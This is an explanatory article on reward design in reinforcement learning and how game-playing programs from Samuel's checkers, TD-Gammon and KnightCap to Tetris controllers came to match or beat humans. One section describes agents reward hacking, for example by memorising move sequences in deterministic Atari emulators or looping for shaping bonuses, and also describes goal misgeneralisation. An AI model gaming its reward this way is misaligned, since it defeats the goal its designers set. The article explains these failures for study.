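# Reward design and superhuman play in reinforcement learning, from chess and Tetris to robot soccer

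## What a reward is and what counts as beating humans

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or the learner, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Nobody tells it which action was correct. In supervised learning, by contrast, people supply labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and the program learns to label new ones.

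Games suit reinforcement learning well. A computer can easily run a game millions of times, the rules and usually the outcome are clear, and programs can be compared with human players. Physical robots are slow and break, which is why, according to *Rewards for Robots*, a chapter from an introduction to artificial intelligence for general readers, the greatest successes have come in domains that a computer can simulate perfectly. Programs now play chess and Go better than any person, but robots do not yet play soccer better than people do. The value of such comparisons depends on what the designers rewarded and how they measured human performance.

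### The learning loop

*Rewards for Robots* explains the method with a toy version of robot soccer. A robot dog stands facing a ball. The *state* is what the program can perceive of the dog's situation, here just the number of steps to the ball. The dog has three *actions*: Forward, Backward and Kick. The *reward* is 10 for kicking the ball and 0 for everything else, including a kick that misses. An *episode* is one run of the game, from the starting position to the successful kick. On every move, the program reads the state, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state.

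The rule it uses to pick actions is its *policy*. An untrained dog's policy is random. In the chapter's imagined first episode, the dog starts twelve steps from the ball, wanders back and forth, kicks at nothing, and reaches the ball by luck on move 351. The direct route is twelve Forwards and a Kick, and a random policy has about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of producing that sequence on the first attempt.

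Training aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If R₁ is the reward after the first move, R₂ the reward after the second and so on, the return from the start of a five-move episode is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + γ⁴R₅

Longer episodes continue the pattern. Take γ = 0.8 and a half-trained dog that starts two steps from the ball and wastes its first move:

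| Move | Steps from the ball | Action | Reward | Return from this move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Backward | 0 | 4.096 |
| 2 | 3 | Forward | 0 | 5.12 |
| 3 | 2 | Forward | 0 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 1 | Forward | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | Kick | 10 | 10 |

The return for the whole episode is 0.8⁴ × 10 = 4.096. The last column is easiest to fill in from the bottom, because the return at any move equals the reward for that move plus γ times the return at the next. A dog that walked straight to the ball would have needed three moves, for a return of 6.4. Without discounting (γ = 1), both episodes would have a return of 10, so the dog would gain nothing by reaching the ball sooner.

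The dog stands two steps from the ball twice in this episode. Its return from there is 4.096 one time and 6.4 the other, because the return depends on what the agent does next. A *value function* is the learner's estimate of the return it will collect from a given situation. For a dog that plays perfectly, the value of standing two steps away is 6.4.

The simplest learners keep these estimates in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, all zero at first. After the first successful kick, the entry for "zero steps, Kick" becomes 10. In some later episode, the dog steps forward from one pace away and reaches the ball, where the entry for Kick is already 10, so the entry for "one step, Forward" rises to 8. The effect of the reward spreads back from the ball in this way, one state at a time. In noisier games, the program moves each estimate only part of the way towards its new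 target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. In a simulation with starting distances of up to 25 steps, the dog learned to play perfectly from any distance in about three hundred episodes.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never discover a better one, so it must sometimes explore by trying other actions. A table also cannot list every chess position or every image on a video screen, so most modern systems replace it with a neural network. This is a function with many adjustable numbers that takes the state as input and can give sensible estimates for new states that resemble ones it was trained on.

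### Goal, reward, evaluation function and score

Accounts of game-playing programs often confuse four things, including the intended goal and the reward. The *intended goal* is what the designers want done, whether or not they have expressed it as a number. The *reward* is the number they give the learner. In chess the two are close, because the designers want a program that wins and can give it 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

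An *evaluation function* scores positions to help a program choose a move. A chess program cannot search every line to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of moves and scores the position it has reached, for instance by counting nine for a queen and one for a pawn. Unlike a reward, this score need not be used for training, and a program with a handwritten evaluation function and no learning has no reward at all. A program can also learn a value function from rewards and then use it to evaluate positions in its search. Counting pieces can work well enough in a search but still make a bad reward, because a learner rewarded for captures may find ways to take pieces and lose the game.

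A game's on-screen score can also serve as the reward. In Breakout, an Atari game of the 1970s, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks. Higher rows earn more points, and the game ends after five lost balls. Atari's designers created the score for human customers, and decades later researchers used it as a reward. The London laboratory DeepMind built a program that taught itself nearly fifty Atari games. According to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, its only inputs were pixel positions and game scores. The score here is a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that the designers reward in place of the intended goal. It often works well, but that depends on the game, and no property of the learning method guarantees it.

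### Delay, shaping and self-play

The dog's reward is *sparse*, meaning it comes only at a rare event. A reward for winning at chess or Go is also sparse, since the learner may receive nothing until the last move, and then a single 1 or −1. In a forty-move win, the eleventh move may have been brilliant and the thirtieth a blunder that the opponent failed to punish, yet the same 1 follows both. Working out which moves earned the win is called the credit assignment problem. Itamar Arel, a computer scientist interviewed by Communications of the ACM, places it at the core of intelligence.

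Learners have two basic ways to assign credit when the reward comes only at the end of a game. One is to credit every move in a won game. Over many thousands of games, good moves turn up in more wins than bad ones do, and the accidents average out. The other is to keep a table of position values and credit a move as soon as it leads to a position the learner already rates highly, so that value spreads backward from the end of the game. The discount factor γ has to suit the length of the game. At the first of forty moves, a final reward of 1 is worth about 0.68 with γ = 0.99 but less than 0.0002 with γ = 0.8, which is too little to learn much from.

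Sparse rewards also leave an untrained agent with nothing to learn from, or sometimes with mostly penalties. In the Atari games Pitfall and Tennis, random play brings far more penalties than points. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that agents in these games effectively learn to do nothing, which in Tennis means never serving.

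The usual remedy is a *shaping reward*, an extra reward for intermediate progress. It speeds up learning but can also change what the agent learns. Suppose the dog's trainer adds a bonus of 5 for each step that brings it closer to the ball. A dog already at the ball can kick it for 10 and end the episode, or it can keep stepping back and then forward forever. At γ = 0.8, the stepping has a return of 0.8 × 5 + 0.8³ × 5 + …, or about 11.1, which is more than the 10 for kicking. Without discounting, any positive bonus would make stepping the better choice. Potential-based shaping, a special form whose bonus is the discounted change in some function of the state, leaves the best policies unchanged.

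A learner of chess or Go needs an opponent as well as a reward. Human opponents are slow, and a fixed program has fixed weaknesses that the learner will come to rely on. In *self-play*, the learner trains against current or past copies of itself. Its opponents improve as it does, so games stay close enough for their results to be informative. Only computing power limits how many games it can play. However, the learner meets only the positions that its copies bring about, and playing well against them does not guarantee that it will play well against opponents with a different style.

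### Yardsticks for "superhuman"

A program is superhuman if it is stronger than the best humans under stated rules. The simplest test is a match. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, won four games out of five against Lee Sedol, whom Communications of the ACM called the best Go player in the world. The human opponent in a match is trying to win and knows how, but a match is short. If two players are exactly equal, a given one will win at least four games out of five about 19 per cent of the time, so the score alone would not have shown that AlphaGo was stronger. A match result also does not show how much hardware the program ran on, how long the human had to study its style, or whether the organisers narrowed the rules to suit the machine.

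Ratings pool the evidence of many games. The Elo system, which chess uses, gives each player a number and turns the difference between two numbers into an expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. For a difference of D points, the stronger player's expected score is close to

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

as FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from an older handbook of the international chess federation, puts it. A gap of 200 points gives 0.76, and the official table in the regulations that FIDE (2023) applied from March 2024 has the same figure. The stronger player should thus collect 76 points from a hundred games, for instance with 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. After each game the ratings move by the difference between the actual and the expected score, multiplied by a constant K. For an established player rated 2400 or more K is 10, so beating someone 200 points weaker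 earns 2.4 points and losing to the same person costs 7.6.

Only differences between ratings matter on this scale, which the regulations call arbitrary. Adding 500 to every rating would not change any prediction. If a program has played only other programs, its rating can't be reliably compared with human ratings until some programs in that pool have played humans. Ratings also depend on thinking time. If either player is rated 2400 or above, a game counts only if each side has at least two hours for sixty moves, and a program's lead at one minute a game may not hold in games that long. Beyond a gap of 735 points, the table puts the stronger side's expected score at 1.0, so further wins give little information about how much stronger it is.

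Most Atari games are for one player, with nobody to beat, so researchers compare scores. The scales differ wildly from game to game, and the *human-normalised score* puts them on a common footing. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post about DeepMind's Atari program, defines it as

100 × (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A human-normalized score sets random play at 0 per cent and a chosen human tester at 100. *Agent57* (2020), a paper on a later Atari program of the same name, lists Breakout scores of 1.7 for random play, 30.5 for the average human and 790.4 for the program. The program's normalized score is therefore (790.4 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 2,739 per cent.

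A human-normalised score depends heavily on the human baseline, because its denominator is the gap between the human's score and that of random play. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, *Atari-5* (2022) lists baselines of −18.55 for random play and −16.4 for the human, who was evidently losing badly. The gap is only 2.15 points, so a program that drew level, with a score of 0, would register 863 per cent. The human baseline is low in many other games too. Toromanoff and colleagues put the human world records on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400 per cent, while Rainbow, then among the strongest learning programs, had a median of about 200 per cent. They therefore describe the usual human baseline as a beginner's, although Google Research describes the player as a professional games tester.

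They proposed the world record as the 100 per cent mark instead. On that scale, Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.2 per cent, and it beat the record in two games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) makes the same objection to the claim that Agent57 was superhuman because it had passed the average-human baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. The objection is sound as a point about the word "superhuman", since nobody would use it of a chess program for beating an average player.

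Comparisons with human records are also biased, but in the humans' favor. A record is the best single performance anyone has registered, while a program's score is normally its average over many episodes. Players also set their records over several hours, but most studies stopped the program after 30 minutes, and some after five. In easy games such as Atlantis, where a competent program never dies, the score grows with the time allowed, so a 30-minute limit yields six times the score of a five-minute one, and a record reflects the player's stamina more than skill.

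Neither kind of score accounts for reaction speed. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and a program that can change its action every few frames can react faster than any human. The newsletter article *Leveling the Playing Field* points out that studies differ widely in how often they let the program press a button. The scores also don't account for practice. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, one kind of learner may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while an average person usually works out even wholly new mechanics in under ten hours.

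### Three ways for play to go wrong

A program can do well on any of these measures and still not do what its designers wanted. These failures fall into three groups by what would fix them: a different reward, a corrected game, or more varied training.

Sometimes designers reward the wrong behaviour. The dog that shuffles beside the ball is doing what it was rewarded for, and so is a chess program that captures pieces but loses the game. More training makes such behaviour worse, because the agent gets better at earning the wrong reward.

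In other cases the reward is reasonable, but an agent can earn it by exploiting a flaw in the game or simulator. The Arcade Learning Environment, the software in which most researchers run Atari games, is fully deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore memorise a long sequence of moves and replay it for a high score without responding to anything on the screen. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend "sticky actions", a remedy from earlier work in which the software sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one (they set the probability at 0.25). This lowers the scores of methods that exploit the determinism without harming those that learned to react to the game. *Reward hacking*, the common name for gaining a high reward through behaviour that fails the intended goal, covers both flaws in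 the game and badly chosen rewards. Which of the two is at fault can be a matter of judgement, since a designer who cannot fix the game may instead change the reward so that the agent gains nothing by exploiting the flaw.

Even when the reward is right and the game is sound, the learned behaviour can fail in situations that training did not include. The game researcher Julian Togelius and his colleagues argue, as Popular Science reports, that even small changes to a game's design can undo a program that was superhuman at the original. Usually the program becomes incompetent, but it can also stay competent and pursue the wrong goal, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. For example, a robot dog with a camera and a compass might train only on fields where the ball lies to the north. "Go to the ball" and "go north, then kick" earn identical rewards on those fields, so no one can tell from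 the training record which policy the dog has learned. If the ball lies to the south instead, a dog with the second policy will walk away from it.

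## Checkers, backgammon and chess, 1959 to 1998

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote his first checkers program in 1952 and had a version that learned by 1955. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a program could learn to play better than its author after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. His program received no explicit reward for winning. The backgammon and chess learning programs of the 1990s kept much of his method and added that reward.

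### Samuel's checkers player

The program chose its moves by searching at least three moves ahead, and further when captures were pending, and scoring the positions it reached. It then worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always pick the move worst for the program. The best score it could secure against such an opponent was the *backed-up score* of the current position. An evaluation function produced the scores by adding up features of the board, such as mobility, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel supplied 38 features besides the count of pieces. The program used 16 of them at a time, replaced those that seemed useless, and set the weights itself.

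To set them, it needed some sign that a weight was wrong. Samuel reasoned that the quality of the evaluation function matters less the further ahead a program looks, so a score made after a search is more trustworthy than one made on the spot. The program therefore recorded its score for the position at each of its turns. One turn later, it subtracted that number from the backed-up score of the new position. Samuel called the difference delta. Suppose the first score was 4 and the backed-up score was 10. The delta of 6 suggests that the first score was too low, so features that had pushed it up should get more weight and features that had pulled it down should get less. (In practice the program kept a running correlation between the sign of each feature's contribution and the sign of delta, and derived the weights from the correlations.)

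A program that learns this way can evaluate positions consistently and still play badly, because delta measures only whether its evaluations agree with one another. Samuel conceded in a footnote that the program might keep only features unrelated to good play, such as the number of squares on the board. That number never changes, so delta would always be zero and the program would correct nothing, even though it had no basis for preferring one move to another.

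To fix this, he computed piece advantage separately, counting a king as one and a half ordinary pieces, and gave it a weight that learning could not change. He described this term as, in effect, one of the instructions that define the machine's task. If its sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at that game.

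Piece advantage was thus a proxy objective for winning. It ruled out the square-counting program, but it also meant that other features got their weights largely by predicting captures. Samuel doubled the corrections when a change in the piece count contributed to delta. Piece advantage was a good proxy because a player loses at checkers by being unable to move, which usually means having no pieces left. It helped less once the program was ahead and had to finish the game. After 28 games of training, the program still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king sat in a double corner.

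The results of whole games did affect learning, though crudely. In self-play, one copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied its weights. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero to get it unstuck. A loss could indicate a problem with Alpha's evaluation, but not which feature caused it.

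Samuel also tried a simpler learner that memorised positions along with the scores backed up from its search, eventually storing some 53,000 of them. It had the same problem as the robot dog without a discount factor. With two kings against one, nearly every move leads to another winning position, so a program that scores all wins equally can keep moving without ever winning. Samuel reduced each score slightly for every move it was backed up through the search, which made the program prefer quick wins and slow losses.

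The memorising program became a "better-than-average novice". The program that adjusted its weights played extremely poorly for its first seven games. Good amateurs who played it during games 15 to 21 found it "tricky but beatable", and by game 28 it was described as "a better-than-average player". Alpha lost to Beta five times in the last seven of those games, even though the play was improving. Beta had inherited Alpha's earlier gains, so the score between them was a poor measure of how strong either was. In a 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported a greatly improved program that still could not outplay checkers masters.

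### Temporal-difference learning

Richard Sutton later turned Samuel's comparison of successive evaluations into a general method, *temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning. At every step the learner predicts the final outcome, then moves each prediction towards the next one. After the last move, it uses the actual outcome in place of the next prediction. Samuel's method could leave a constant evaluation uncorrected, but TD learning corrects it because it will be wrong at the end of most games. The robot dog's table of estimates is a simple case of the same idea.

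Gerald Tesauro, also of IBM, applied the method to backgammon. Two players roll two dice to move 15 pieces each in opposite directions around a board of 24 points. A player can hit a lone enemy piece and send it back to the start, but cannot land on a point that holds two or more enemy pieces. The first player to bring every piece home and then off the board wins the stake, which doubles if the loser has taken none off (a "gammon"). Each of the 21 different rolls can be played in about 20 legal ways, so a turn has several hundred possible continuations. This makes deep search impractical, so a strong program has to judge positions well.

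*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that evaluated board positions with a neural network. For each position, the network estimated the chances of four outcomes: a plain win or a gammon, for White or for Black. The reward came only at the end of the game, as four numbers recording which outcome had occurred. To move, the program scored the position after each legal move and chose the move with the best expected result.

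Take a single output, White's chance of a plain win, and call its value at step t of the game Yₜ. After each move the program changes every weight w in the network by

Δw = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × (gₜ + λgₜ₋₁ + λ²gₜ₋₂ + …)

The small number α sets the speed of learning. The middle factor is the amount by which the estimate has just changed. Each gₜ is a gradient, the rate at which Yₜ changes with w. The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions and gives the method its full name, TD(λ). After the final move, the outcome z replaces Yₜ₊₁.

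Suppose α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, and consider one weight over three positions:

| Position | Estimate Y | Gradient g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.1 |

When the game reaches position 3, the estimate rises by 0.20. The bracket is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.008. The network's earlier estimates for positions 1 and 2 now look too low, and the change in the weight raises them. The weight would rise by 0.006 with λ = 0, which counts only position 2, and by 0.010 with λ = 1, which also counts position 1 in full.

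If White then wins, z is 1 and the surprise is 0.25. The bracket is now 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.3, and the weight rises by another 0.0075. If White loses, z is 0, the surprise is −0.75, and the weight falls by 0.0225. The fall is larger than the rise because the network estimated White's chance of winning at 0.75 just before the end.

### TD-Gammon against the experts

The network began with random weights and played both sides. Early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games, and ended almost by accident. Within a few thousand games, it learned to hit the opponent's pieces and to avoid leaving its own lone pieces exposed. It learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands of games.

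*Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter from a draft of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, lists the versions and their results. The last column is the total divided by the number of games.

| Version | Self-play games | Turns searched | Opponents | Result | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 300,000 | 1 | Other programs | Tied for best | – |
| 1.0 | 300,000 | 1 | Robertie, Magriel and others | −13 in 51 games | −0.25 |
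| 2.0 | 800,000 | 2 | Various grandmasters | −7 in 38 games | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | 2 | Robertie | −1 in 40 games | −0.03 |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | 3 | Kazaros | +6 in 20 games | +0.30 |

TD-Gammon 0.0 received little more than the positions of the pieces as input. Tesauro reports that his best network of this kind trained on 200,000 games. Version 0.0 matched Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. The versions that challenged experts, from 1.0 on, also learned to evaluate positions through self-play, but their input included features that Tesauro had designed by hand for Neurogammon, such as the strength of a blockade.

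The match results alone are not enough to judge how good the program was. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, trailed version 2.1 until the last game and won the session by a single point. Players can offer to double the stakes during a game, and a gammon, a win that counts twice, is then worth four points, so a couple of lucky rolls could have reversed the result of either of the last two matches. Robertie thought version 2.1 came within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans, and that its steadiness would make it the favourite in a long session. Kit Woolsey, one of the game's leading analysts, rated its positional judgement far above his own.

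Better evidence came from *rollouts*, in which a computer compares two moves by playing out each resulting position thousands of times with different dice and counting the results. According to *Applications and Case Studies*, Tesauro's later rollout analysis showed that version 3.1 had a "lopsided advantage" over top humans in moving pieces but only a "slight edge" in decisions about doubling the stakes. Tesauro had left the stakes out of self-play training, so the program made doubling decisions afterwards by putting the network's estimates into a formula from the 1970s.

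Using a program's rollouts to judge its own moves is somewhat circular, and Tesauro acknowledged that an imperfect player could in theory give misleading results. Tournament play offered an outside check. For thirty years, nearly every expert who opened with a 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had used the 1 to "slot", moving a piece from the 6 point to the 5 point. This exposed the piece but offered a strong position if the opponent failed to hit it. In 1992 Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout that favoured "splitting" instead, which uses the 1 to separate the two rearmost pieces by moving one from the 24 point to the 23. A few top players tried it and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play. TD-Gammon could correct the experts' habits because it had learned from the outcomes of its own games, while Neurogammon, trained on expert moves, had much less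 chance of doing so.

### Why self-play worked in backgammon

Tesauro offered several explanations, two of which depend on the dice. Random rolls push the learner into positions it would not have chosen, so it explores widely even though it always makes the move it rates best. The dice also help end games. Pieces move backwards only when hit, so even random players finish eventually and the learner receives its reward. In a game without chance, two copies of a bad player could repeat the same few moves forever, or settle on a terrible strategy that works only against itself. Tesauro noted that researchers had seen such failures in checkers, citing Samuel's work, and in Go.

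Dice also mean that moving one piece by one point usually changes the chance of winning only a little. Neural networks learn gradual functions like this more easily than abrupt ones. In chess, by contrast, a position under perfect play is a win, a loss or a draw, and shifting one pawn may change the result.

In backgammon, simple ideas are also useful early in training. The first things the network learned, such as that exposed pieces are bad, need only a weighted sum of what is on the board. Such a sum already plays better than a typical human beginner, and the network could refine it later. The network's estimates also didn't have to be exact, because the positions it compared on any one turn were so alike that the errors mostly cancelled. Those errors were often a tenth of a point or more, which would otherwise have been too large for choosing between good moves.

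These explanations made Tesauro cautious about other games. He thought a weighted sum might play chess or Go worse than a beginner, because a piece's value in those games depends so much on the pieces around it. He also thought a learner would need an artificial source of randomness to replace the dice.

Pollack and Blair (1996), in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, questioned whether TD learning explained the program's success. They instead trained a network of about 4,000 weights by hill-climbing, which makes random changes to a network and keeps those that win against the current version. The network became a competitive backgammon player, and they concluded that TD-Gammon owed its success more to self-play and the nature of backgammon than to the learning rule. Tesauro, in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied that their player was substantially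 weaker than his 1992 networks when both faced the same benchmark program. He suggested that hill-climbing had found only the part of the strategy that a weighted sum can express. If he was right, backgammon's structure explains why crude methods can play it fairly well, and TD learning accounts for much of the further improvement needed to reach expert play.

### Deep Blue and KnightCap

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match without using reinforcement learning. It relied on very fast search on special-purpose chips and an evaluation function that its designers had built largely by hand. Its victory is therefore no evidence for or against the methods that Samuel and Tesauro had used.

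Meanwhile, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver at the Australian National University were testing whether TD learning could work in chess. One obstacle was that tactics make chess positions hard to judge without searching ahead, since a player who is a queen up may lose that advantage on the next move. TD-Gammon's first version had looked only at the positions directly after its own move. In *KnightCap*, they adapted the update rule to work with search and called the result TDLeaf(λ).

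Baxter and colleagues' program KnightCap searches ahead from each position in a game to find the line in which both sides make their best moves. The position's score is the evaluation of the last position on that line, the "leaf", so TDLeaf applies the TD(λ) rule to the leaves instead of the positions on the board. The reward for the game's result replaces the final prediction, as in backgammon. Baxter and colleagues set λ at 0.7, so an unexpected change in the evaluation three moves later corrects the present evaluation with 0.7³, or about a third, of its full weight.

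Samuel had found that when an opponent blunders, the program's evaluation suddenly rises, and the program may wrongly credit its own earlier position. He made smaller corrections when the evaluation rose. KnightCap, which faced the same problem, ignored any rise unless it had predicted the opponent's move.

KnightCap began with standard values for the pieces, such as 4 pawns for a knight and 12 for a queen, and zero for everything else it could measure. It played people and other programs on the Free Internet Chess Server. After 25 games without learning, its rating in blitz, or fast chess, was about 1650, roughly that of a decent club player. The researchers then switched learning on, and over 308 games in three days the rating rose to 2150, which they equate with a human master. Their companion paper, *TDLeaf(lambda)*, gives 2100. Both figures are uncertain by about 50 points. Two repeat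 runs ended at a similar level, though one took nearly twice as long.

The learned weights also did slightly better than a set the researchers had tuned by hand, by perhaps 50 to 100 points. Like Samuel, the researchers had fixed one weight, in their case the value of a pawn, but only to make the others easier to read. When they let it vary, it fell by less than 7 per cent in 1,764 games. Because KnightCap learned from the results of games, it did not need a fixed material term to keep its evaluation sensible, at least when it started from sensible values.

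The rating was for fast games on one server, so it does not show master strength in slow tournament play. KnightCap later often beat International Masters at blitz, but it routinely lost badly to faster programs that searched more deeply. It searched about 6,000 times more slowly than Deep Blue, and Baxter and colleagues doubted that better evaluation could make up for such differences in speed.

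KnightCap's progress depended heavily on its starting values, and also on its opponents. When the researchers set every weight to the value of one pawn, so that a queen was worth no more than a minor positional advantage, its rating began at about 1250 and reached only 1550 after more than 1,000 games. In another run, KnightCap started with the usual piece values but learned from 600 games against itself, about twice as many as in the original experiment. The self-trained version scored 11 per cent in a 100-game match against the version trained online, a gap of about 360 points by the Elo formula.

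Baxter and colleagues give several reasons. Chess has no dice, so a program that always plays its preferred move tends to repeat similar games against itself. Human opponents forced KnightCap into positions that it misjudged and that strong players knew how to reach. Players on the server also prefer opponents of similar strength, so KnightCap faced stronger opponents as it improved. However, the experiment tested self-play without added randomness, which Tesauro had expected to struggle. At about the same time, Beal and Smith mixed random moves into self-play and obtained sensible values for the chess pieces within 2,000 games. About twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess at superhuman strength by self-play alone.

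## Tetris from 1996 on: cleared lines as the reward

Researchers began testing learned value functions on Tetris in 1996. The game seemed well suited to the methods that had worked in backgammon, because its pieces arrive at random, like dice rolls, and every game eventually ends. It also needs no opponent. Until 2013, however, these programs did far worse than simpler ones. A programmer had tuned the first of the simpler programs by hand, and the next got its weights from a search that tried random values and kept the best.

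### The research game and the console game

In Tetris, pieces of four cells fall one at a time onto a board 10 columns wide and 20 rows high. The player turns each piece and moves it sideways as it falls. When a row is full, it disappears and everything above it moves down. The game ends when there is no room for the next piece. Burgiel proved in 1997 that every game must end, because no player can survive certain sequences of pieces and a random generator will eventually produce one.

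*Building Controllers for Tetris* (Thiery and Scherrer, 2009) describes the simplified version of the game that most researchers use. The program receives the board and the current piece as input, but not the next piece. It picks a column and an orientation without time pressure, and the piece drops straight into place. Each cleared line earns one point, so the undiscounted return is the number of lines cleared in the game.

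People play under different rules. *Tetris™* (Sibert, Gray and Lindstedt, 2015) describes a version given to volunteers in which pieces fall at 1.25 rows a second at first and at 10 rows a second by level 9, when a full drop takes two seconds. Players can see the next piece. By the researchers' count, clearing four lines with one piece earns 13.3 times as many points as clearing four lines one at a time. Only the long straight piece can clear four lines at once, so players stack four nearly complete rows, leave one column open and wait. The reward used in research is the same however the lines are cleared, so a program has no reason to risk waiting.

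Tetris is hard even when the player knows the whole sequence of pieces in advance. Demaine, Hohenberger and Liben-Nowell showed in 2003 that maximising the number of cleared rows in this *offline* version is NP-complete, as *Approximate Dynamic Programming via a Smoothed Linear Program* (2009) reports. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly as the board and the sequence grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Because knowing the pieces in advance can only help, the three researchers took the result as a sign that the ordinary game is hard too, according to Science News. The result applies to the worst case and does not rule out excellent play on typical random pieces. Thiery and Scherrer computed the best possible player for a 5-by-5 board, and that player clears 13.7 lines on average. The full board has about 6 × 10⁵⁹ configurations, far too many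 for the same calculation.

### Features and scores

Nearly all the programs score the board that each legal placement would produce and choose the placement with the best score. Their evaluation function is usually a weighted sum of features, like Samuel's in checkers. One of the most common features is the number of holes, which are empty cells with a full cell somewhere above them. A row with a hole cannot disappear until the player clears whatever covers the hole.

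In 1996 Tsitsiklis and Van Roy described the board with two features, the number of holes and the height of the tallest column. Their program's scores were low, but a program that always took the highest immediate reward usually scored nothing, because most placements clear no line. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis added the height of every column and the differences between neighbouring columns, bringing the total to 21 features. Kakade, and later Farias and Van Roy, kept these features and changed the learning method.

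Pierre Dellacherie, who called himself an average Tetris player, did much better without any learning. He chose six features, set their weights by trial and error, and arrived at

score = −(landing height) + (eroded cells) − (row transitions) − (column transitions) − 4 × (holes) − (wells)

Landing height is the height at which the piece comes to rest. The eroded-cells value is the number of rows cleared times the number of the piece's own cells that vanish with them. Transitions are changes between full and empty along a row or column, so a ragged board has many. Wells are narrow shafts that only a straight piece can fill neatly, and the penalty for a well grows disproportionately with its depth. A placement that lands one row lower but leaves a hole gains 1 point for the height and loses 4 for the hole, and it normally loses another 2 for the extra column transitions.

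Szita and Lőrincz then automated the tuning with the cross-entropy search method, and Thiery and Scherrer applied it to better features. *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris* (Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer, 2013) reported a higher score with a form of reinforcement learning. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2017) collected most of these results. All the boards are 10 columns wide.

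| Player | Method | Rows | Lines per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996 | Value learning | 16 | about 30 |
| Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1996 | Value learning | 19 in effect | about 2,800 |
| Kakade, 2002 | Policy gradient | 20 | about 6,800 |
| Dellacherie, 2003, original rules | Tuning by hand | 20 | 660,000 |
| Dellacherie, simplified rules | Tuning by hand | 20 | 5,200,000 |
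| Farias and Van Roy, 2006 | Linear programming | 20 | about 4,500 |
| Szita and Lőrincz, 2006 | Cross-entropy | 20 | 350,000 |
| Thiery and Scherrer, 2009 | Cross-entropy | 20 | 35,000,000 |
| Gabillon and colleagues, 2013 | Classification-based policy iteration | 20 | 51,000,000 |

Clearing 51 million lines takes about 127 million pieces. A person placing one piece a second without a break would need four years.

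Small differences in the table mean little, because scores depend heavily on details of the rules. Under the original rules, each piece needs room to appear at the top of the board, which is why Dellacherie's player has two entries. Thiery and Scherrer found that its average of 5.2 million lines fell to 2.5 million on a board one row shorter. It fell to 850,000 if the program could choose a placement that lost the game even when other placements did not. Scores also vary by chance from game to game, with a standard deviation about as large as the average, so even a 100-game average is uncertain by about 20 per cent.

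### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds good weights without working out which move deserves credit for which line. It describes each weight by a bell curve with a mean and a variance. In every round it does the following:

1. Draw a batch of random weight settings from the bell curves.
2. Play a game with each setting and count the lines.
3. Keep the settings with the highest counts.
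4. Move each bell curve to the mean and variance of the settings it kept, and start again.

Take an imaginary player with two features, holes and maximum height. Both means start at 0 and both variances at 100, so most of the weights fall between −20 and 20. Five random settings play one game each:

| Setting | Weight on holes | Weight on height | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | −4 | 30 |
| B | 7 | −9 | 1 |
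| C | −8 | −10 | 42 |
| D | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| E | −5 | 6 | 2 |

Using only the five totals, the method keeps the best two, A and C. The new means are −10 for holes and −7 for height, and the new variances are 4 and 9, so the next batch will penalise both features.

The drop in variance from 100 to 4 and 9 is also risky, because the search gets stuck near the first decent weights it finds if the bell curves narrow too soon. Szita and Lőrincz therefore tried adding noise to every variance after each round. A constant noise of 4 would make the variances in the example 8 and 13. They used Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's features, drew 100 sets of weights each round, played one game with each and kept the best ten.

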